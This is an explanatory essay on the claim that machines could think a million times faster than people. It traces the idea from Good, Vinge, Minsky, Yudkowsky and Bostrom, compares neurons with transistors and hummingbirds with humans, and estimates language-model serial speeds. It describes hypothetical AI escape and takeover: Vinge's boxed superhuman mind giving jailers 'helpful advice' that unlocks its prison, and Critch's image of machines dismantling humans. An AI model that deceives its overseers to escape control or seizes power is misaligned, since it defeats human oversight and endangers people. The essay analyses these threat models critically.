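# Thinking a million times faster than humans: what the speed-up argument for an intelligence explosion assumes

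## The claim that machines could think a million times faster than people

The speed-up argument concerns what artificial intelligence (AI) could do once machines can think about as well as people. It starts from the fact that a computer's electronic parts switch millions of times faster than the brain's nerve cells can fire. Proponents infer that a machine mind could think millions of times faster than a human one, and so do a year's worth of thinking in about half a minute. They expect this to transform the world suddenly, because a mind that fast could do centuries of science overnight, and some of that science would go into building better machines.

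The speed-up argument usually appears with a broader idea, the intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. The two ideas have separate histories, and a person can accept either and reject the other, though people often treat them as one.

### Where the claim came from

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people could, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under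 control.

Speed plays no part in that passage. The explosion comes from skill at design, and it would still happen, though perhaps more slowly, if the machine thought at a human pace. Good knew about the speed gap between electronics and neurons, but he brought it up when estimating cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed the price of a machine with at least human-level intelligence, and explained that it was high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons. He added that his guess might be too high, since future electronic components would run "some million times as fast as a neuron". Presumably he meant that one fast component could do the work of many slow neurons, taking them in turn, which would make the hardware cheaper.

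By 1965 Good was less sure that a machine's speed could make up for having fewer parts than the brain. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, a lead of "say a million" over the brain, but still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He put the cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another). A component a million times faster than a neuron could do the work of a million neurons by standing in for them one after another. Matching five billion neurons would therefore take five thousand such components, even without counting the synapses. Good allowed that he could be wrong, because a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain with unreliable ones. He was relying on the millionfold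 speed advantage to match the brain, and did not suggest that the machine would then think a million times faster than a person.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made speed central to the argument in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's passage and his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and places the passage in a longer history of how fast problems get solved. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask "what if", which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap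 as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He called the moment when this happens the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used the figure of a million in his talk when responding to proposals to keep a superhuman machine locked up and use only its answers. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house, with a thin data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to open the door. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the jailers. Vinge called a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weak superhumanity". He contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind run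 at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. He also complained that too much speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak form.

A year later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, directly inferred how fast machines could think from how fast their parts work. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Minsky pointed out that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, and concluded that people could design machine descendants that think a million times faster than humans do. To such a being, half a minute might seem like a year, and an hour like a human lifetime. Minsky thought the computers of his day also lacked flexibility, which he considered the strength of human thinking. A person who gets stuck looks at the problem in another way and tries again, while a program of the time would halt or produce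 nonsense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, then restated the case in terms of physical limits in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He compared how often neurons fire, how fast signals travel along them and how much energy each operation gives off with what physics allows, and found the brain far from the limit on all three. He concluded that it would be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one without making it smaller, running it colder or using quantum computing. This does not establish who might build such a brain, how, or when.

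Yudkowsky also answered the natural objection that a fast mind would still have to wait for slow human hands to carry out its orders. He imagined a human civilization inside a box that could affect the outside world only through mechanical arms moving at a few microns per second. Its people, he argued, would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms, and he expected a fast machine mind to do the same.

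People still make the claim, with much the same emphasis on physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions".

### Converting thinking time into clock time

Two terms make the arithmetic easier to follow. The *speed-up factor* is how many times faster than a human a machine does the same sequence of mental steps. *Subjective time* is the amount of thinking a mind gets done, counted in the time a human would need for it. (The word "subjective" carries no claim that the machine feels anything.) The conversion is a single division:

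clock time = subjective time ÷ speed-up factor

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a speed-up of one million, a subjective year takes about 31.6 seconds and a thousand subjective years take about 8.8 hours. (Yudkowsky rounded these down to 31 seconds and eight and a half hours.) At a speed-up of 10,000, a subjective year takes about 53 minutes.

| Speed-up factor | A subjective year takes | A subjective millennium takes | One second on the clock holds |
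|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 100 years | 10 seconds of thought |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 year | 17 minutes of thought |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 36.5 days | 2.8 hours of thought |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 seconds | 8.8 hours | 11.6 days of thought |

These figures count every hour of the year. A person who works 2,000 hours a year spends far less time thinking on the job, and a machine thinking a million times faster would get through that working year in about seven seconds.

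The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated such conversions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. This fits the table, since a four-hour afternoon at that speed holds about four and a half years of unbroken thought. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

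Bostrom also describes how the outside world would look to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. When a friend drops a teacup, the mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a bit generous, since a cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would be an hour and a quarter for the mind. But the example still shows that nearly all of such a mind's time would pass without anything outside visibly moving.

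### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass a human one, only one of which is speed. Entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, summarise his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Vinge's "weak superhumanity" corresponds roughly to speed superintelligence and his "strong superhumanity" to the quality form. He had no separate name for the collective form.

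The speed form and the collective form are easy to confuse because both get more thinking done per day. The difference between them is the difference between *serial speed* and *throughput*. Serial speed is how fast a series of steps can be done when each depends on the one before. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work that many processors or copies do in parallel.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one, since the group has to wait for its quickest member to find it. The example can be extended to looking up a hundred unrelated facts, where ten people can split the list and finish about as soon as the one fast person. But if each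 answer determines what to look for next, nine of the ten people have nothing to do, and the fast person finishes in a tenth of the group's time.

Two systems can do the same total amount of thinking and still have very different abilities. A million copies of a mind running at human speed do a million years of thinking in a year, and so does one mind running a million times faster. But only the fast mind can finish in about nine hours a chain of reasoning that would take one person a thousand years. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a sceptical post by a self-described beginner in machine learning, identifies faster serial thought as the special power of a speed superintelligence. Minsky and Yudkowsky were also claiming faster serial thought when they described a year of thinking done in half a minute. Good's "ultraparallel" machine instead gets its strength from throughput.

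### The argument in five steps

Put in order, with each writer supplying a part, the speed-up argument runs as follows.

1. **Electronic parts are faster than neurons.** This is a matter of physics, and engineers and physiologists can settle it by measuring both.
2. **So machine thought can be faster than human thought.** Physics sets the upper limit here. How near a real machine comes to the limit is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how many operations have to follow one another to make up a single thought.
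3. **Faster thought solves more problems, and harder ones.** This is an empirical claim about minds and about problems. It could be true of some kinds of problem and false of others.
4. **Solving problems faster speeds up progress, including progress in AI.** This claim is partly empirical and partly about society, because research also takes experiments, equipment, money and the cooperation of other people. If progress in AI speeds up, the argument loops back, and the machines that come out of it may be faster or better still.
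5. **Whoever has the faster progress gains power over the rest.** This is a claim about society: how rivals react, how quickly a lead grows and whether others can copy it. In its strongest version the leader gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

Few people who use the argument rely equally on all five steps. Minsky infers step 2 from step 1. Vinge's example of a prisoner goes almost directly from step 2 to step 5, because a mind that out-thinks its jailers can escape by giving them good advice, without any new technology. Good argued for an intelligence explosion using the part of step 4 that concerns AI, but he based his argument on machines' ability rather than their speed, so most of his case would still hold if someone proved that machine minds must be slow.

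The size of the claimed speed-up, a million at the first two steps, also changes during the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a present-day version of step 4, arguing that AI that can stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Compressing thirty years of progress into three years is a speed-up of ten times, and compressing it into three months is a speed-up of 120 times. Even the larger figure is thousands of times smaller than a million. Doubts about how much of the speed would carry over into science are as old as the claim. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a note at the end, warning that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very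 long time to make headway on them.

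## Comparing transistors with neurons, and people with hummingbirds

Most published speed-up factors fall between ten thousand and ten million. Each writer takes something a computer does quickly and divides its rate by the rate of the nearest thing a brain does. The factors differ because the writers compare different things, and because only some of them allow for a machine needing many steps to do what a neuron does in one.

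### Firing rates

Bostrom's ratio is probably the best known. In a part of *Superintelligence* that the research group AI Impacts reproduces as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 hertz (Hz), meaning 200 spikes a second. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons. He puts a modern microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion ticks of its clock a second, and so:

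2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

Bostrom argues that if a neuron can fire at most 200 times a second, the brain can't fit many steps into a short time when each has to wait for the last. He estimates that anything it does in under a second, such as recognising a face, uses not much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by running enormous numbers of neurons in parallel, but it can't quickly do a calculation that needs thousands of steps in a row. Many important algorithms need that many, so Bostrom expects a mind with both parallel and fast sequential processing to do many tasks far more efficiently than a brain can. That would be true even of a machine that took as long as a person to understand a sentence, so his claim is narrower than "machines will think ten million times faster".

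The ratio also depends heavily on which neurons are used for the comparison. The 200 Hz figure is a peak rate, and most neurons fire far more slowly most of the time. The best guess in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* is that an average neuron in the human brain fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. (Many published averages are higher because recordings tend to miss the roughly 90% of neurons that hardly fire at all.) Using that average, a 2 GHz transistor is between one billion and twenty billion times faster. Some people put the fastest neurons at around 1,000 Hz, which gives a factor of two million.

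A neuron's peak firing rate is a fairer measure of its serial speed than its average rate. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for nearly all of that second, and it can respond within milliseconds when a signal arrives. The factors in the billions therefore reflect infrequent firing more than slow responses.

### Signal speeds

Another way to get a large number is to compare signal speeds. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while signals inside a computer typically travel at about 200 million metres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light. The ratio is about 1.7 million, which people round up to two million. In the passage from AI Impacts, Bostrom uses the full speed of light, 300 million metres per second, on the grounds that processors can communicate optically, and his figures give a ratio of 2.5 million.

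The speed ratio also depends on which nerve fibres are used in the comparison. An article in The Conversation gives 70 to 120 metres per second for the thick, insulated fibres that link the spinal cord to the muscles, but only 0.5 to 2 metres per second for the thin, uninsulated fibres of pain receptors. Using the thin fibres would give a larger ratio, of 100 million or more.

Faster signals save less time in a larger machine. A signal at 120 metres per second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 1.25 milliseconds, and a computer signal covers that distance 1.7 million times faster. But if the computer fills a hall 150 metres long, its signal has a thousand times as far to go and crosses only about 1,700 times faster than the brain's. Bostrom uses signal speed to work out how big a mind could be. If a signal must travel between any two points and back in under 10 milliseconds, a brain can't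 be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. A designer can use faster signals to make a system larger or quicker, and the ratio of two million applies only if the whole advantage goes to speed.

### A thousand steps for every spike

Both calculations treat one event in a machine as worth one event in a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares drop that assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They put the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second and transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) at billions of switches a second. Taking one billion, the raw ratio is ten million again, because both numbers are half of Bostrom's. The two authors then suppose that doing the work of a single spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another:

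speed-up factor = transistor operations per second ÷ (spikes per second × operations in sequence per spike)

1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

The book's online companion explains why the comparison allows a thousand transistor changes per neural spike. It starts with a deliberately naive model of the brain, in which every neuron is either firing or not at a given moment. Engineers could store that pattern in transistors and hard-wire the rules that turn it into the next pattern, and the device would run at transistor speed. It probably wouldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and rise and fall at different rates. It also couldn't learn, because its rules would be fixed in the wiring. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow for much more detail. They imagine that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change a thousand times in series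 for each spike, as if the pulse met 999 interactions along its path and each one altered the next.

The number of transistors doesn't enter the formula. Hundreds of them working in parallel make the machine larger and more expensive but not slower, because only the length of the longest chain of dependent steps matters.

The comparison is meant to show how quickly the abstract work of human-style thinking could be done in principle. It is "not meant to be a prediction" of how many operations it takes to simulate a biological neuron down to its chemistry. It also covers only the passing on of a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The authors know of no consensus on how much that computation would take, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain ran to well over a thousand steps, since biology tends to do things in parallel.

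The result depends mostly on that last judgement. The thousand is an allowance chosen because it seemed generous, and the speed-up shrinks in proportion if the true number is larger. A hundred thousand steps per spike would leave a speed-up of 100, and ten million would leave none. Bostrom's reasoning about short chains in the brain gives some support for a small number, but it concerns how many neural events follow one another and doesn't settle how much happens inside each.

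| Quantities in the comparison | Machine | Brain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate and average firing rate | 2 GHz | 0.1 to 2 Hz | 1 to 20 billion |
| Clock rate and peak firing rate | 2 GHz | 200 Hz | 10 million |
| Speed of light and fastest nerve fibres | 300 million m/s | 120 m/s | 2.5 million |
| Signals in computers and fastest nerve fibres | 200 million m/s | 120 m/s | 1.7 million |
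| Transistor switching and peak firing rate, at 1,000 steps per spike | 1 GHz | 100 Hz | 10,000 |

The largest figure in the table is two million times the smallest, so the choice of what to compare matters about as much as the speed-up itself. All the figures describe parts, and critics dispute whether such ratios measure the speed of thought at all. One critical post is titled *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

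### People as plants and rocks

Writers on AI mostly use these ratios to help readers picture the difference in speed. In the lines Milan quotes from Bostrom's falling teacup example, the friend who dropped the cup is as slow as the cup. His awareness of the coming crash spreads slowly through his brain and out along his nerves, and his body gradually stiffens into what Bostrom calls a "frozen oops". At 10,000 times human speed, a reaction that takes the friend a fifth of a second would take about 33 minutes to watch.

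Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the same picture to argue that AI is dangerous. He had spent about twelve years explaining the danger to people, who often asked him for a single story of how things might go wrong. When he gave one, they would think of a way to avoid that disaster and conclude that there was no problem. So he now tends to begin with speed, which doesn't depend on any one story and applies equally to a single powerful AI and to an economy of them. He says transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds may eventually run ten million times faster than people. He then plays a slow-motion film, shot as a train pulls in, in which people hardly move.

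After the film, Critch asks his listener to imagine a year in which such minds are making decisions all over the world. For them the year would last ten million years. Humans would seem as still as plants or rocks, and the machines could take them apart for biofuel or carbon atoms if they got round to building the means. He compares this to how little regard human civilisation has for plants and insects.

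The arithmetic supports the comparison with plants. A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second. To a mind running ten million times faster, the walker would seem to advance about 12 millimetres a day, a reasonable pace for a growing shoot. At Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000, the walker would cover half a metre an hour, so a snail would be a better comparison. The film shows a much smaller slowdown than either. Critch describes it as slowed by about 100 times, but a reader who looked up the frame rates (filmed at 1,300 a second, played at 50) calculated that it was nearer 26. Another reader thought a speed-up of ten million wildly implausible and one of a hundred entirely plausible, and added that the argument mostly works at a hundred.

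Critch tried the argument on about thirty people and showed the film to roughly half of them. Everyone seemed to him to become more thoughtful, and those who saw the film seemed to spend longer coming up with their own ideas about what might go wrong. He judged this informal trial himself, and it bears on whether the argument persuades people, not on whether it is right. Readers objected that quick decisions don't by themselves make drones fly faster or people act sooner.

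The plant comparison also involves a difference in ability. People have power over plants partly because plants are slow, but mainly because plants can't plan, talk or make tools. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on intelligence at different timescales, points out that plants act by growing in particular directions, and that their behaviour looks much more coherent in a speeded-up film. A plant might shade its neighbours and stunt them. That is a kind of competence, but a plant that did it ten million times faster still couldn't plan, talk or make tools. When Critch's listeners picture humans as plants, they are likely to imagine a gap in understanding as well as speed, and a transistor's switching rate gives no reason to expect a gap in understanding.

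### The hummingbird

Living things already run at different rates, and the hummingbird is among the fastest. *Ultra Instinct* lists the beat of its wing among the things that happen too fast for people to notice. A ruby-throated hummingbird weighs between 2.5 and 4.8 grams, according to *Adipose energy stores, physical work, and the metabolic syndrome*, and burns energy very quickly for its size. If people would look slow to a machine, they presumably look a little slow to a hummingbird too. How much faster does a hummingbird live than a person, and what does it gain from the extra speed?

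Metabolic rate per gram, the energy an animal uses each second for each gram of its body, is one measure of pace. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) lists a resting human at about 0.0012 watts per gram and a starling at 0.012, ten times as much. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 0.01 for birds in general and up to eight times the resting rate for hovering hummingbirds. That comes to about 0.08 watts per gram, around 70 times the figure for the resting human. A sprinting person also uses many times the resting rate, so the gap is a good deal smaller when both animals are working hard. *Single-molecule, full-length transcript sequencing provides insight into the extreme metabolism* of the ruby-throated hummingbird reports that hovering hummingbirds have some of the highest metabolic rates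 of any vertebrate, and that sugar moves through their bodies up to 55 times faster than in mammals that don't fly.

Heart rates differ less than metabolic rates do. Small fruit bats, like hummingbirds, have a high metabolism, and *Cyclic bouts of extreme bradycardia counteract the high metabolism of frugivorous bats* reports heart rates in one species of between 173 and 1,066 beats a minute, with an average of 766 in flight. A human heart beats about 70 times a minute at rest and can reach about 200 in hard exercise. The heart of a flying bat thus beats about four or five times as fast as that of a person running hard.

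Perception is closer to what the speed-up argument is about. Healy and his co-authors tested whether small animals with high metabolic rates can see faster changes. They used the critical flicker fusion frequency, the lowest rate at which a flashing light looks steady, which they put at 60 Hz for humans. An animal with a higher figure can see flicker where a person sees a steady light, and can follow quick movements that a person sees as a blur. They collected published figures for 34 vertebrate species, from an eel at 14 Hz to a ground squirrel at 120 Hz, and fitted a statistical model that accounted for how closely related the species are and how much light each normally lives in.

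Small animals with high metabolic rates did resolve faster flicker, but the effect is modest. A tenfold rise in metabolic rate per gram went with an increase of about 13 Hz, and 10 kilograms less body weight with an increase of 2 Hz. Living in dim light mattered more than either, with a drop of 41 Hz. The data don't include a hummingbird, but putting a three-gram bird with a small bird's metabolism into the model gives a little over 90 Hz, about one and a half times the human figure. The model predicts 95 to 97 Hz for three small songbirds in which *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* measured up to 146 Hz, which is still less than two and a half times the human rate.

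These differences are far smaller than a factor of a million. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* finds that most animals' metabolic rates per gram fall within a factor of about 30, even though their body masses span about eleven orders of magnitude. Flicker fusion varies more. The extremes in *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a systematic review, are a snail at 0.57 Hz and a beetle at 300 to 500 Hz, though the team that measured the beetle (from a pit organ rather than its eyes) said the figure wasn't accurate. Even if it were, the beetle would be less than a thousand times faster than the snail and at most about eight times faster than a person. Biology has no example of one creature living a million times faster than another, so nobody can learn from nature what happens when two such creatures meet.

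The small differences between species don't match differences in intelligence. In the list from Healy and colleagues, the goldfish (67 Hz), the iguana (80) and the pigeon (100) all resolve faster flicker than a human does, while the rat (39) is slower than any of them. Faster vision helps with particular tasks, such as catching insects in flight or escaping predators. Even in those tasks, one fast part of an animal may not help if another is slow. Tiger beetles run too fast for their vision to keep up, so they have to stop periodically during a chase to find their prey again. Healy and colleagues suggest a related reason why large animals see rapid changes less finely: their heavy bodies can't react quickly enough to use the extra detail.

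Living at a fast pace also takes a lot of energy. A hovering hummingbird burns sugar it drank only minutes earlier, and at night, when it can't feed, it lives on its reserves. *Reversal of the adipostat control of torpor during migration in hummingbirds* describes how, if these fall too low while enough of the night remains, the bird enters torpor, in which its metabolism slows and its body cools. Andean hillstars, which live at about 4,000 metres, cool to near 7°C on winter nights, according to *Seasonal Expression of Avian and Mammalian Daily Torpor and Hibernation*. The fruit bats also save energy at rest, by repeatedly slowing their hearts to 200 to 250 beats a minute. Despite their speed, neither animal dominates much beyond the flowers or fruit trees where it feeds.

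Most of the energy that a hovering hummingbird burns goes into its flight muscles, so its metabolism is a poor guide to how fast its brain works. Flicker fusion is a better guide, but many of the measurements come from electrodes that record the response of the retina, and an animal with a fast retina may still make decisions at an ordinary speed. Nerve signals have less distance to travel in a small animal, which should save some time. Otherwise there is little evidence that small brains work faster, and among mammals the same brain regions seem to fire in much the same way regardless of brain size.

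A believer in the speed-up argument would also expect the narrow range among animals. Animals all think with neurons, which work by much the same chemistry in a hummingbird as in a human, and a limit on neurons needn't apply to silicon.

A hummingbird's mind isn't a sped-up human mind. Even the starling, a much bigger bird, has a brain of only about 2 grams, compared with a human's 1,300, and no increase in speed would give a hummingbird language or arithmetic. Vinge made the same point with his speeded-up dog. Testing the idea of a speed superintelligence on animals would require two animals with the same brain running at very different speeds, and evolution hasn't produced such a pair.

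## From component speed to speed of thought

Engineers can run the same mind-like program on different computers and time it, which they can't do with animals. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are neural networks, in which each layer of simple units works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. They run on chips whose clocks tick a billion or more times a second. If clock speed determined how fast they think, these models would already think millions of times faster than people. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, explained why they don't in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024).

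### From a billion ticks to fifty tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. For each token, the model does a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers from input to output. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a large grid of stored numbers by the numbers from the previous layer. Erdil added up how long this takes on an A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI companies use in large numbers.

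The A100's clock ticks slightly more than once a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), but hardly anything useful happens within one tick. Reading from the L1 cache, a small store of data on the chip, takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the time needed to set up the calculation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks. Using the chip efficiently requires large multiplications, which take at least about 100 microseconds each.

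Erdil then took a typical model with about 100 layers, each containing at least two multiplications that have to follow one another:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

This gives 50 tokens a second, which he thought was not far from human reading speed. At the A100's top clock rate of 1.41 GHz, one token takes about 28 million ticks. The clock is about ten million times faster than a neuron, but the model takes more than ten million ticks to produce a piece of a word. These figures describe the hardware of the time, and later systems produce tokens much faster.

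Adding GPUs raises throughput without shortening this chain. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, and each layer depends on the layer before, so a second GPU assigned to the next token can't start until the first GPU finishes. It can serve a second user in the meantime, which doubles the total number of tokens per second, but the first user still waits as long as before.

Even a single GPU has spare capacity when it serves one person. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model with seven billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) on one A100. The chip has to read all 14 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token, which takes 7 milliseconds at about 2,000 gigabytes a second. One user can therefore get at most about 145 tokens a second, while the chip's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000. Operators use the spare capacity by serving many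 people together, since the chip can read a weight once and apply it to everyone's text. *SiFAR* (2026) notes that they accept more latency (the delay before each result arrives) in exchange for higher total throughput.

### Splitting up the multiplications

Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds assumes that each GPU gets enough work to keep it busy, so it isn't a physical minimum. An operator can instead split each multiplication across many GPUs. The 200 multiplications must still run one after another, but each takes less time. At the 4.5 microseconds that Erdil gives for the smallest multiplication, all 200 would take 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens a second.

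*How fast can we perform a forward pass*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, works out how far such splitting can go. It divides each matrix into square blocks, one for each GPU. If the operator shrinks both the side of each block and the number of inputs processed together by a factor of *k*, each GPU has *k*³ times less arithmetic to do. But each GPU also spends more of its time waiting for data, so it works at only 1/*k* of its capacity. The multiplication therefore finishes *k*² times sooner, which means that halving the chips' efficiency makes it four times as fast. The gains run out when memory and network delays, one or two microseconds a step, take up most of the time.

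Steinhardt estimated that Chinchilla, a language model that does 160 multiplications in a row, would take 4 to 5 microseconds for each multiplication and about 0.7 milliseconds for the whole pass. This assumes that between 512 and 2,048 A100s work on one model and that the network connecting them doesn't slow them down. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word, some 350 times longer. By the same measure, Erdil's 50 tokens a second is already several times faster than reading.

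Speed depends heavily on the network connecting the chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models the fastest speeds that present and near-future chips could reach. When several chips share a multiplication, they have to combine their partial results before the next step can start. The study assumes that this happens three times in every layer and takes 1.5 microseconds each time on a large system. A model with 100 layers would then spend 0.45 milliseconds per token combining results, and couldn't exceed about 2,200 tokens a second even if memory access and arithmetic took no time.

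In the same study, the top speed of a 70-billion-weight model for one user rose from 486 tokens a second on 8 chips to about 2,100 on 128. Sixteen times the hardware made the model a little over four times faster. Giving each chip its own group of layers, like stations on an assembly line, increased total output but did not raise the speed for a single user. Davies and colleagues concluded that better hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or new algorithms.

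Erdil (2025) later examined the trade-off between cost and serial speed in *Inference economics of language models*. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, network latency is a critical bottleneck for fast models, though people discuss bandwidth more often. So Erdil's chain can run perhaps twenty to forty times faster than his first estimate on existing types of chip, at a higher cost, but this is still thousands of times slower than the clock rate suggests.

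### Counting the steps that have to wait

The argument was disputed again in 2025 after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand transistor operations for each neural spike and estimate a 10,000-fold speed-up. One critic called the passage an egregious error, and another called it utterly false. Critics commonly objected that a spike represents much more computation than the book allows. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, asked on the discussion site LessWrong what the mistake was supposed to be.

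Harms argued that the critics should have counted serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, because it alone determines the top speed if the builder can keep adding hardware. A spike could stand for a billion operations and still have a serial depth of less than a thousand, and Harms saw no reason to expect a greater depth.

The same reasoning applies to the multiplications in Erdil's chain. A commenter on Erdil's post pointed out that multiplying two matrices with *N* rows and *N* columns takes only about log *N* operations in sequence. Each number in the answer is a sum of *N* products. With enough circuits, a machine can work out all the products in one step, add them in pairs, and then add the results in pairs, so that each round halves the number of terms. Large models often have matrices about 8,192 numbers wide, which would take one step of multiplication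 and 13 rounds of addition:

200 multiplications × 14 steps = 2,800 steps per token

If each step takes eight ticks of a 1 GHz clock, a reasonable figure for multiplying two numbers on an ordinary processor, a token takes about 22 microseconds. The machine then generates about 45,000 tokens a second, 900 times Erdil's figure. This estimate leaves out the time it takes to move numbers between circuits.

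The commenter thought that physics would probably allow a millionfold speed-up of human-level thought, but that looks very hard for a network as deep as this one. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, estimates that a brain running at about 100 Hz thinks at about ten tokens a second. A million times that rate is ten million tokens a second, or one every 100 nanoseconds. Running 2,800 steps in 100 nanoseconds would need a 28 GHz clock even if each step took only one clock cycle. A processor cooled with liquid nitrogen set a record of about 8.8 GHz in 2012, and later records are only a little above 9 GHz. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* notes that ordinary clock rates have risen slowly since they reached 3 GHz in 2002. A millionfold speed-up would therefore need faster parts or a network that thinks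 in fewer steps.

One critic of the book tried to count the steps a real chip would need for a single round of spikes among 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others. The critic treated the round as a multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices, which takes about 700 billion operations. That would occupy an H100 (the A100's successor) for about a millisecond, or a million ticks, compared with the thousand allowed in the book. But a round of spikes only requires multiplying one matrix by a single column of 7,000 numbers, which takes about 100 million operations. Even a full millisecond would be ten times faster than the neurons, which the critic assumed take a hundredth of a second per round.

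### What each side conceded

A commenter called Max H defended the comparison between clock rates and neuron firing rates differently, treating both as rough guides to power density, the power a device uses per unit of volume. A high-end desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If its working layer is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for a brain. In 2025 Max H put the difference at roughly 10,000 times, but the figures above, which come from an earlier comment, give 100,000 times.

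Max H argued that silicon already runs close to its physical limits for heat and clock speed, while the brain runs nowhere near them. Once a machine can do the brain's computation at all, its builders should be able to supply it with far more power, which usually increases serial speed.

This inference works only if silicon uses about as much energy per operation as a brain does. Erdil estimates that an H100 and a brain can each perform about a million billion operations a second, but the chip uses 700 watts and the brain 20. If silicon needs 35 times as much energy for the same work, a 10,000-fold advantage in power density gives a speed-up of only about 290 times. Chip designers can also use the power to run more operations at once instead of running each one faster, and in GPUs they have mostly done so.

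Max H's explanation persuaded one critic, who had accepted that AIs could run quite a bit faster than humans but had called the transistor argument invalid. The critic withdrew the objection and described the book's argument as "directionally correct". Another commenter disagreed with the withdrawal, arguing that a spike probably takes well over a thousand transistor operations and could take billions. Max H thought this misread the passage, because the thousand counts only operations in sequence. Another sceptic then accepted that a much higher maximum serial speed could be a big deal, but thought it far from clear that such an AI could outwit human society.

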